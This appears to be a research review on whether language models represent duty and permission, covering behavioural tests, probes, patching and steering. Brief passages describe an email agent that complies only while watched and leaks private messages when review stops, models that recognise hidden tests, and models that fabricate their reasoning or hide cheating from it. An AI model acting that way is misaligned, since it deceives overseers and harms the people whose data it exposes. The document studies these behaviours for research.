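A model can go wrong at a different point when answering multiple-choice questions. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, mainly on school science questions with four options. They trained probes to identify the winning option at different places in the prompt. In the middle layers, the probes could already identify it right after the last option, before the word "Answer".

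Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order to test whether the probes were detecting the option or its letter. After the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the winning option but no longer its new letter. Near the point of reply, they could identify the new letter but no longer the position. The models seem to choose an option first and look up its letter later, so a model can choose correctly and still print the wrong letter.

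Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a compatible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). They gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Internal features that mark a correct answer were active on "1945", and certain attention heads used them to find which option's letter to give. When the researchers weakened those features on "1945" and strengthened them on another option, the model's answer shifted.

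If models handle moral questions this way, some of the bias towards particular letters could arise after the model has reached a verdict. But Wong and colleagues could read only the chosen option's *position* in the list, and a request for advice has no list. Their result separates the choice from the letter, but doesn't show that the choice takes a form the model could use when answering in other formats.

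### How much each result should count

We can weigh black-box results with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The numbers below are invented, and the starting odds are even, so the hypothesis of a stable normative model begins at 50%. The investigator has already balanced the answer formats in every row except the fifth.

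| Result | Probability under a stable normative model | Probability under local consistency | Ratio | New probability of a stable normative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt gets the same answer 20 times | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 51% |
| Familiar formats agree on a familiar case | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Familiar formats agree on a new case | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.89 | 65% |
| Unseen formats agree on a new case | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 80% |
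| Raw yes/no answers disagree | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 45% |
| Unseen formats disagree on a new case | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 20% |

Repeating one prompt measures how random the model's answers are, but it does little to decide between the hypotheses, since a single learned route would also give consistent answers. Raw yes/no disagreement is also weak evidence, because a bias towards one word can produce it. Any disagreement that remains in Huang's stance measure should count for more. Huang's finding that ratings and free answers largely agree belongs around the second and third rows, because ratings and requests for a decision are both common in training data.

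A sceptic might dispute these likelihoods and argue that separate routes learned from the same texts would agree 60% of the time even in unseen formats. The ratio in the fourth row would then be 0.80/0.60 = 1.33, and the probability would rise only to 57%. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by deliberately training small models with separate routes and measuring how often the routes agree.

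Several successes are also weaker evidence than multiplication suggests. If a model passed the test in the fourth row on three new cases, multiplying the ratio of 4 for each case would give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. But the training texts may have covered similar cases. Suppose that, under local consistency, there is a 10% chance that they covered cases like all three, which would make the routes always agree, and that otherwise the routes agree on each case one time in nine. The chance of passing one test is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, but the chance of passing all three is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101. A stable normative model passes all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the ratio is about 5 and the probability 83.5%. After one success, a test with a different weakness would be more informative than two further tests of the same kind.

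The table also doesn't help rule out a single scale of goodness, which predicts much the same results in every row. Ruling that out still requires testing supererogatory acts, which are good but not obligatory.

### Is a robust pattern of behaviour enough?

The two imaginary systems are indistinguishable from outside, but some philosophers would not see this as a problem. On their view, if both systems would apply a norm correctly in every circumstance, both have the norm, regardless of how they work inside.

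In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend a version of this view. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's claim that a citizen must be able to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They argue that Rawls's real concern was reliability rather than inner motives, since people who comply for strategic reasons will defect when it suits them. What matters, then, is how someone would act when compliance becomes inconvenient, and "we do not need to peer into their hearts" to find out. We can test this more thoroughly in AI systems than in people, for instance by running the same system through one vote where it is in the majority and another where it is in the minority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have the full capacity Rawls described.

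On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view, a robust commitment could come from scaffolding that intercepts a system's proposed violations before it can act. But we wouldn't say that someone respects her colleagues' privacy just because her computer blocks every attempt to open their mail. A defender could reply that the filter is part of the system, and that the whole system has the commitment. That may be a good reply about whether to trust the system, but it helps less in working out whether the language model inside it represents permission.

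Some people require that a model's right answers be caused by the right kind of internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of *use* applies this requirement to beliefs. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block supported a similar requirement for intelligence with an imaginary machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in a vast stored list. Most people feel that such a machine understands nothing. No real model could store a list that long, but the example shows that we care about how a system produces its answers. This also matters in practice, because an investigator can test a model in only some circumstances, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict what it will do in others.

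For norms in *groups* of AI agents, a behavioural definition is easier to defend. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, count a regularity as a norm if it passes three tests:

- The members of the group come to behave alike.
- The regularity depends on how members react to each other. They must be able to influence one another and to reward or punish in ways that change behaviour. Animals that all drink at the only waterhole fail this test.
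- Similar groups can settle on different regularities, as countries have done with the side of the road on which people drive.

Anagnou and Salge cite simulations in which simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. The prices the algorithms settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. Such a group seems to have a norm although no member represents any duty. Conversely, a single model that understood obligation perfectly would have no norm under their definition, because there would be nobody to react to it. The definition therefore can't settle whether a model represents duty, but researchers studying that question can still follow the order Anagnou and Salge recommend. They would detect a norm from behaviour first and look for the mechanism afterwards, so that they don't assume it must resemble the human one.

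### The book that contradicts itself

Others, including Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, think it is a mistake to ask what a model really believes. Batson compares a model to a book that calls pizza the best food on page five and pasta the best on page 17. Asking what the book really thinks makes no sense, he argues, because it is a book. He was speaking to the journalist Will Douglas Heaven for "The new biologists", an article in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), and The Decoder quotes his remarks in *AI models don't have a unified "self"*.

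According to The Decoder, the comparison comes from experiments in which Claude used one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that "Bananas are yellow" is true. These experiments are probably from the 2025 study by Kamath and colleagues, which uses the same example and has Batson as a co-author. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to retrieve the colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, others responded when they clashed, and these heads led directly to "Yes" or "No". When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, the answer changed to "No".

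This is some of the best evidence that a model can have separate routes for different types of question, though it concerns facts and an older model. But the study doesn't show that the routes are unconnected. Both could use the same internal features for "banana" and "yellow", and failing to find a retrieval step doesn't show that there isn't one. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

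The same heads also helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The route was therefore specific to a type of question but general across subjects. If duty works this way, one mechanism might check "This act is forbidden" for emails, promises and medical consent, while a different one produces advice. An investigator who varied only the subject would find consistent answers and miss that there were two mechanisms.

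The book comparison is a good argument against the idea that a model must have an opinion behind its answers, but a weaker one against asking whether the answers have a common source. A railway timetable has no opinions, but whether pages 5 and 17 come from the same database is still a factual question. If they do, one correction to the database will change both pages in the next edition.

### Models as actors

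In the remarks that The Decoder quotes, Batson also suggests that when a model contradicts itself, it may be as if "you're talking to Claude and then it wanders off", leaving something else in its place. Shanahan and colleagues give a more definite version of this idea, in which a chatbot role-plays a character and each reply narrows the range of characters it could be. On this view, "I would never read a colleague's email" is a line that suits the character, and it is no better a guide to the model's beliefs than an actor's lines are to the actor's.

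A model that plays different characters in different conversations could still pass the tests of the deontic square. Suppose that in 70% of new conversations it plays a strict character that calls reading the email forbidden, and in the other 30% an indulgent one that calls it permitted. The probabilities of the two answers, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to 1, as coherence requires, because each character is coherent. Huang's formula would give a stance of 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, which looks like moderate disapproval, a view that neither character holds.

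Asking about a second act can help distinguish this mixture from one hesitant judge. Suppose the investigator also asks, in the same conversation, about lying to get out of a dinner, which the strict character also condemns and the indulgent one also allows. If the model is a mixture of the two characters, it should give both acts the same verdict. A judge who decided about each act separately, with a 70% chance of condemning it, would give different verdicts 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The test isn't decisive, because a model may adjust its second answer to fit its first without playing any stable character.

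On the role-play view, the norms in question belong to a character the model plays. If later training makes one character dominant, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose, we can still ask whether a single internal state encodes that character's judgments about duty.

### Always complying, or complying when watched

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar test commitment on the assumption that a system behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. They mention that it might recognise the test, but set the problem aside. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) build their argument in *Norms at a Price* on that problem. They imagine two versions of an email agent that must never disclose private messages. One always complies. The other complies while someone reviews its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards some private messages to rescue a stalled negotiation.

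Training works only on behaviour that someone scores. A model that always complies and one that complies only when scored behave identically in those situations, so they receive the same scores and updates, and the training record can't distinguish them. Baum and colleagues argue that hidden tests don't solve this problem, because their results have consequences, which makes them scored situations too. A model may also learn to recognise a hidden test. They conclude that behavioural training can never *certify* unconditional compliance.

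This seems right about certification, but hidden tests can still provide evidence. Suppose a conditionally compliant agent mistakes 5% of hidden tests for real use and breaks the rule each time. It would have a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing 100 independent tests. A perfect record would therefore be strong evidence against this kind of agent, though it wouldn't help rule out one that recognises every test.

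Unlike the imaginary systems with identical answers, the two email agents would behave differently from each other if nobody were watching. Both might still represent disclosure as forbidden. The second could have a stable normative model that governs its answers about duty but not all of its conduct. Reading internal states may help distinguish the agents, though Baum and colleagues warn that a probe has the same problem if researchers have checked it only against observed behaviour.

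### A model's account of itself

Asking the model how it reached its verdict would give only weak evidence, even if it replied that it had first worked out whether the act was forbidden and then answered the question. People often describe their moral reasoning this way, so a model with separate routes to its answers could have learned that description from their texts.

A model's account of its own working can also be false. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that when Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's internal activity on a problem that came with a hint, they found that the model had made up its working afterwards to fit the hint. Training can make this worse. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in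 its reasoning.

Self-reports still have some value, however. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. This doesn't show that a model can report how it handles duty, which would need a separate test.

Self-reports are most useful when an investigator can check them. She could ask the model which new facts would change its verdict on the email, then present those facts in fresh conversations. Suppose the model predicts that the colleague's consent would change the verdict but the colleague's rank would not. If both predictions are correct, she has found that the model's answers agree in one more format, whether or not the model has any insight into its own workings.

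## Reading duty and permission from hidden states

A researcher with access to a model's weights can look for duty and permission in its hidden states. The usual tool is a linear probe. To build one for permission, she runs descriptions of many acts through the model, saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and labels each act 1 if it is permitted and 0 if it isn't. She then fits the formula

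P(y = 1 | h) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and wᵀh is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights. The constant b shifts the total, and σ turns it into a probability, as in Huang's curve. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2.0 and −1.0, and the weights were 1.5 and 0.5 with b = −1, the total would be 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The probe would then give the act a 0.82 probability of being permitted. A hidden state in Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 numbers.

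Researchers train the probe by searching for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which also penalises large weights so that the probe relies less on chance patterns in the training examples. The language model itself doesn't change. The weights also define a direction, and moving a hidden state along w raises the probe's output. Researchers can therefore compare two probes by the angle between their directions.

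If a probe does well on cases it hasn't seen, the hidden state contains something that tracks the label, but it may not be the property the researcher had in mind. If all the forbidden acts in her examples are violent, the probe may be detecting violence. A high score on new cases also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A high score on the training examples shows almost nothing, because a probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones.

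### Five ethical frameworks

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They used six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached about 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

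Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other four frameworks. They reasoned that if the models judged everything on one scale from good to bad, each probe should do about equally well on every framework. In Llama 3.3 70B, the deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue, while the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the models don't reduce ethics to a single dimension.

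Poor transfer between these tasks doesn't show that a model has five separate frameworks. We should expect it even if the model has a single scale of goodness, because the labels mean different things in different frameworks. The virtue prompts describe a behaviour and a trait, and ask whether the behaviour reflects the trait. The answer is yes both for "She kept the lost wallet" with "dishonest" and for "She returned the lost wallet" with "honest", so placing the two acts correctly on a scale of goodness wouldn't help predict the label. The utilitarian prompts present two scenarios, and the label records whether the more pleasant one came first.

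Xu and colleagues also looked for scenarios on which the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed. If the probes give probabilities p_d and p_u, their conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Probe readings of 0.1 and 0.9 give a conflict score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Readings of 0.1 and 0.6 give 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, because the second reading is close to 0.5, the undecided point. The researchers had three of the models answer high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios ten times each, and measured how evenly the answers split between the two options. Higher conflict correlated with more evenly split answers in Mistral 7B (r = 0.36), Llama 3.3 70B (0.32) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.29).

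Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only 13% of the variation in stability. Xu and colleagues suggest that competing internal signals may make the answers unstable, but they acknowledge that difficult scenarios could cause both the conflict and the instability. The utilitarian labels are a problem here too, because if a probe has learned to tell which of two scenarios is more pleasant, it is unclear what it means when its output differs from that of a probe about duties.

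Further checks, run after the paper was submitted, weakened its conclusions considerably. Rewording the test scenarios without changing their meaning led the probes to make predictions that correlated only weakly with the old ones. Adding the probe directions to the models' hidden states shifted the models between answers A and B but didn't make them more accurate on the ethical questions.

The second result may have occurred because the probes were partly picking up the letter of the coming answer. Every prompt asked for "(A)" or "(B)", and the probes read the final token. A model may already have selected its letter by that point, as Wong and colleagues found with science questions. For the utilitarian questions, the correct letter and the label were the same.

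Xu and colleagues maintain that the transfer pattern and the rise in accuracy through the layers still hold as descriptions. That seems right, but these findings show only that the models' hidden states contain information that predicts the benchmark's labels, and that a probe for one part of the benchmark often fails on another. It doesn't follow that the models represent duty separately from other moral ideas, or in a form that stays the same when the text is reworded.

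### Six moral foundations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) avoided the problem of mixed tasks by giving every probe the same kind of task. The study draws on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The study used three small OLMo models that had not been through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

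Reblitz-Richardson then compared the directions of the six probes using their cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the model with about a billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.26, or an angle of 75 degrees. Probes for six non-moral concepts, such as verb tense and formality, had an average cosine of only 0.013 under the same procedure. The six foundations therefore have separate directions that share a component.

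But these figures depend heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences instead of matched ones, their average cosine rose to 0.53, about twice the 0.26 for moral concepts. The moral figure therefore means little without a control built in exactly the same way.

The samples were also small, with 32 pairs of sentences per foundation for training and 8 for testing. Each probe in the smallest model therefore fitted 2,049 parameters to 64 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of only 79%. Resampling the training pairs gave fairly stable directions in the middle and late layers, which makes the geometry more trustworthy than the sample size suggests. But the probes already did very well in the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so individual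 words were probably enough to classify many of the sentences.

The common component may also be emotional charge instead of morality. Reblitz-Richardson proposed a control that could settle this, using emotional sentences without moral content, but did not run it. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding a narrator's pride or fear, unconnected to the act itself, could reverse up to 20% of models' binary moral judgments.

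Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, they took the average hidden state for moral violations and subtracted the average for ordinary breaches of social norms. Someone breaks a norm in both groups, so the subtraction should partly cancel out a general signal of disapproval.

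The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. For all 35 combinations of a foundation and a base model (one with no training after pretraining), a labelled post would outscore a comparison post more than 55% of the time at the best layer for that combination. The study reports only this lower bound, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a weighted sum of many learned directions called features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress within "care".

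These studies decode the topic of a moral sentence. A probe for permission should give opposite results for reading a colleague's email without asking and reading it at her request, but a probe for topic should give similar results because both are about privacy and trust.

### The nearest studies to a probe for duty

No published study appears to decode all three statuses. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, comes closest, using one probe for whether an act is acceptable and another for how the question is framed. Some questions cite a social rule before asking whether an act is acceptable, and others mention the act's effects on people. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction for framing and another for acceptability.

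Both probes scored 100% on test questions from the same benchmarks as the training questions. The acceptability score is suspicious because Qwen's own answers matched the benchmark labels only 61.3% of the time. The model may represent the right answer but output a wrong one, as Ding and Zhang found for questions about cause and effect, or the wording of the questions may reveal the label.

Shi's test of the framing probe shows how easily the second can happen. On 32 newly written questions, the probe's accuracy fell to 59.4% (19 correct). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five, and a simple keyword search scored 75%. The acceptability direction also needs to be compared with a keyword search.

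Shi also reports that the two probes' readings were almost uncorrelated, and takes this as evidence that the model represents framing and acceptability separately. But the questions paired each framing equally often with each label, so any two accurate probes would give nearly uncorrelated readings on them, however the model arranged the information.

Even a perfect version of this probe couldn't find duty, because it puts obligatory and optional acts in the same "acceptable" class. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026; a different Shi) decoded what they call duty, but as a motive. They gave the model Gemma 4 12B a story about a physician who reports a colleague's insurance fraud, and compared a probe's reading of the physician's motive with the model's own rating. On a scale where 0 corresponds to texts that state the opposite motive and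 1 to texts that state duty, the probe read 0.66 when the physician went to the authorities, while the model's rating was equivalent to 1.26.

This result doesn't bear directly on deontic status, because people can act from a sense of duty when they have no duty, and can do what duty requires for selfish reasons. Wu and Shi's checks are still useful. When they stated outright that the physician acted from professional duty, the probe's reading rose to between 0.84 and 0.92. Without a check like this, a low reading might only mean that the probe doesn't work.

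### Duty without much goodness

A probe for deontic status has to distinguish it from goodness, and models may well conflate the two. Cho and colleagues found that moral content distorts models' grammar ratings. They also wrote sentences in which morality and grammaticality varied independently, yet in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. If a model conflates moral and grammatical goodness, it could easily conflate what is good with what is obligatory.

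Most everyday examples can't reveal such a mix-up, because the obligatory acts that come to mind are good and important, such as rescuing a drowning child or keeping a serious promise. An investigator needs acts whose status and goodness come apart:

| Act | Effect of doing it | Effect of not doing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a borrowed pen that its owner has forgotten | Tiny benefit | Almost none | Obligatory |
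| Donating a kidney to a stranger | Huge benefit | The stranger may die | Optional |
| Reading a colleague's email, finding nothing and telling no one | Almost no harm | None | Forbidden |
| Taking a job that a friend wanted | Real harm to the friend | You stay in your old job | Optional |

As with the borrowed car and the dinner, no cut-off on a scale of goodness could make returning the pen obligatory and the kidney donation optional. The last two rows show the same problem for prohibition, since taking the job does more harm than reading the email.

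Scoring omissions by their consequences doesn't help, because it makes donating the kidney obligatory and returning the pen optional. The scores would have to mark keeping the pen as wrong even though it does no harm, and refusing to donate as not wrong even though someone may die.

The set therefore needs both supererogatory acts and trivial duties. If it had only supererogatory acts, a probe might succeed by associating heroic language with "optional", and if it had only trivial duties, the probe might learn that small, polite acts are obligatory. The set should also include trivial optional acts, such as lending the pen, and demanding duties, such as a firefighter's duty to enter a burning building.

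Many strict utilitarians would object to the labels because they think we must do whatever has the best consequences, even if that means giving up a kidney. A model could coherently hold this view. The investigator should first measure the model's stance with balanced questions, as Huang did, and use only acts that the model itself classifies as optional or obligatory. If the model classifies every good act as obligatory, these cases can't separate being good from being obligatory.

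### Designing a probe for deontic status

Two probes can classify acts as forbidden, obligatory or optional. One distinguishes permitted acts from forbidden ones, and the other distinguishes obligatory acts from all the rest. Optional acts are permitted but not obligatory. The investigator can also check the readings against the deontic square, in which every obligatory act is permitted. If the probes give an act a 0.9 probability of being obligatory but only a 0.3 probability of being permitted, the readings are incoherent.

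The investigator should train the probes on hidden states from yes/no questions and test them on ratings and requests for advice. She has to put the question before the act in each prompt, or read a token that comes after both. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so if the act comes first, the hidden states over the act are identical in every format. A probe that reads those states will transfer perfectly, but the transfer won't be evidence about how the model answers different questions.

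A token near the end of the prompt may already encode the answer the model is about to give, as may have happened in Xu and colleagues' work. If every training question asks "Is it permitted?", the label "permitted" is almost the same as the label "about to answer yes". Half the questions should instead ask "Is it forbidden?", so that "yes" goes with permitted and forbidden acts equally often. The questions for the "obligatory" probe should be balanced in the same way, by including some such as "Is it optional to do this?" alongside "Is it obligatory?"

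The investigator also needs to keep all the wordings of an act on the same side of the train-test split. If she has 300 acts in ten wordings each and splits the 3,000 descriptions at random, nearly every act in the test set will also appear in the training set, and the probe can succeed by recognising the act. She should sometimes hold out a whole topic, such as privacy, as well. *Deontological Keyword Bias* shows that models readily label a sentence deontic when it contains "must", so she also needs to balance the wording. The data should include sentences that use "must" without stating a duty, such as "You must try the soup", and sentences that imply a duty without using "must", such as "He had promised to return the pen". It should also include forbidden acts described with pride and permitted acts described with fear.

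Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can achieve by memorisation alone. The investigator assigns each act a label by coin toss, uses that label for all the act's wordings, and trains a new probe. This probe can do no better than chance on new acts, but it may do much better on new wordings of acts from its training set, because it can match them to the labels it memorised. If it scores 70% on those wordings and the probe trained on real labels scores 75%, most of the latter's score comes from memorisation. A classifier that uses only the words of the prompt provides a second baseline, and Shi's keyword search shows how hard such a baseline can be to beat.

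The last control tests negation. A probe should put "forbidden" and "not permitted" on the same side of its boundary. The investigator can train it on statements such as "Reading the email is permitted" and "Reading the email is forbidden", then test it on "not permitted" and "not forbidden".

Research on truth shows how a probe for duty or permission could fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly but systematically reversed negated ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar reversal about two thirds of the way through two base models. The direction there seemed to track whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After the models' first stage of further training,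 the same kind of probe sorted the negated statements the right way round. This fits the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that training on statements together with their opposites also helps. But a probe trained on both "forbidden" and "not permitted" could learn an unrelated cue for each. An investigator who trains a probe this way should test it on a third expression, such as "off limits".

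### Reading the results

The table shows invented accuracies for three models, each tested on 200 acts per row. The acts in each row are split evenly between the two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obligatory" probe: new wordings of training acts | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| The same test with random labels | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| "Obligatory" probe: new acts, same format | 90% | 91% | 89% |
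| "Obligatory" probe: new acts, new format | 85% | 86% | 54% |
| "Obligatory" probe: trivial duties and supererogatory acts, same format | 81% | 22% | 76% |
| "Permitted" probe: "not permitted" and "not forbidden" | 84% | 82% | 17% |

The first three rows don't distinguish the models. A study limited to those rows could report 90% accuracy on new acts, well above the random-label control, and conclude that all three models represent duty.

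In Model B, the probe reads goodness rather than duty. It transfers to a new format and handles negation, but it gets most of the trivial duties and supererogatory acts backwards, calling the kidney donation obligatory and returning the pen optional. Its score of 22% is far below chance, which suggests a systematic error rather than guessing. Model B might still represent duty elsewhere. The investigator should add some of these acts to the training set, retrain the probe, and test it on the others. If it still fails, she has better evidence that a linear probe can't find duty in these hidden states.

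Model C looks more like a case of local consistency. Its "obligatory" probe does well in the training format, even on the difficult acts, but is close to chance in a new one. Its "permitted" probe responds to the words "permitted" and "forbidden" regardless of "not". Before drawing a conclusion from the 54% accuracy, the investigator should check whether the probe still ranks obligatory acts above the others in the new format. When Reblitz-Richardson's probes for authority and loyalty were moved from short sentences to stories, they classified text as moral or neutral little better than chance. But the moral text still scored higher than its neutral partner along the probes' directions in more than 95% of pairs, so only the cut-off had shifted. If Model C's probe ranked acts correctly 90% of the time, its low accuracy would be a calibration problem and would no longer count against a common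 representation.

Model A shows the pattern we would expect if it had a stable internal model of duty and permission. The drop from 90% to 85% in a new format is small, and with 200 acts the sampling error on each figure is about two percentage points. Its 81% on the difficult acts would be hard to explain by goodness, topic or emotional tone, provided the investigator has balanced those factors.

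A sceptic could still say that Model A computes the status of an act but doesn't use it when answering. Xu and colleagues' probes were also accurate, but pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions didn't improve the models' ethical answers. Liga and colleagues found that adding a direction for the kind of standard involved, such as a moral one, made models more likely to say that a case was a matter of morality, but the effect on their judgments was not specific to moral cases. An investigator can use a probe to find where a common representation of duty might be, but has to change the hidden state to test whether the answers depend on it.

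## Changing internal states to see what a verdict depends on

To find out whether a verdict depends on an internal state, researchers change the state while the model is running. *Activation patching* does this by copying a value from one run of the model into another. Liga and colleagues used it on pairs of phrases such as these:

- Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally
- Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally

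The model's verdict shows in its probabilities for the next word. The researchers add up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", "right" and "good", and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones. Suppose this score is 0.60 for comforting the child and −0.30 for mocking the child, a gap of 0.90 (the numbers are invented). To see what one attention head contributes to the gap, the researchers:

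1. run the model on the "comforting" phrase and save the head's output at every token;
2. run the model on the "mocking" phrase and record the score, −0.30;
3. run the "mocking" phrase again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the rest of the model carry on as usual;
4. subtract the old score from the new one.

If the new score is −0.21, the head's effect is 0.09, a tenth of the gap. The researchers repeat this for each of the other heads. The two phrases need the same number of tokens so that each saved value has a matching position in the other phrase.

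The second phrase determines what the test can find because, as Wong and colleagues note, the altered prompt essentially defines the task. If the phrase had been "Comforting a crying child at the library", only the place would have differed, so patching could only have found heads that respond to the place. Researchers call patching an interchange intervention when they use it to check whether a state plays the role of a named variable in a proposed explanation.

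### Removing a state and adding one

Researchers can also remove a component, a method called *ablation*. They usually replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, so that the output no longer carries information about the current prompt. To remove a direction v of length 1 from a hidden state h, they subtract the part of h that lies along v, giving h − (vᵀh)v. Steering adds the direction instead, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. If h is (2.0, −1.0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then vᵀh is 0.4. Removing the direction gives (1.76, −1.32), and steering with α = 2 gives (3.2, 0.6).

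According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), adding a direction that reliably controls a behaviour should produce the behaviour, and removing the direction should suppress it. One effect can occur without the other. If a model stores the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, although adding to that copy still changes the answer.

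At moderate strength, steering along Shi's direction for how a question is framed shifted the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. Removing the direction had almost no selective effect. Shi fairly concludes that the direction is sufficient to shift a judgment but not necessary for one. Steering alone shows that a model can respond to a state, but removal or patching is needed to show that the model normally relies on it.

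### Three explanations for a "moral" head

If copying an attention head's output shifts a model's verdict on mocking a child, the head may be responding to moral content, to judgments by any kind of norm, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to separate these explanations.

They compared moral pairs with *normative* pairs, which differ by some other standard:

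- prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip)
- etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party)
- aesthetics (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion)
- evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it)

A further set of *descriptive* pairs judges nobody's conduct, for example a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on whether the difference was moral, normative in some other way, or neither. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative pairs, so people see the contrast between the two.

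Each phrase appeared in one frame ending in "is morally" and another ending in "is". In both, two sentences came first, calling a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, because models rarely complete a bare "is" with an evaluative word. The explanations then predict different results:

| If the heads respond to... | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| moral content | They matter more for moral pairs than for normative ones | The same |
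| judgment by any norm | They matter equally for moral and normative pairs | The same |
| the word "morally" | They matter equally for every kind of pair | They hardly matter |

The researchers ran this test on ten heads in each of 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier search using other phrases had identified these heads as moral.

### Measuring a head's share

The effects of all heads can be larger on one pair than on another, which makes raw effects hard to compare. The researchers therefore calculated each head's share of the effects on a pair:

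share of a head = |effect of the head| / sum of |effect| over all heads

Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with four heads:

| Head | Effect: crying child | Share | Effect: tent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 45% | 0.04 | 40% |
| 2 | −0.05 | 25% | −0.03 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 20% | 0.02 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 10% | 0.01 | 10% |

Suppose heads 1 and 2 are the supposedly moral ones. Their share of the effect is 70% on both the moral pair and the prudential one, so dividing the moral share by the normative share gives 1.00, meaning no preference for moral content. Their raw effects add up to 0.14 on the moral pair and 0.07 on the prudential one, which makes them look twice as important for morality. The formula ignores signs, so a head that pushes the verdict the wrong way counts as much as one that pushes it the right way.

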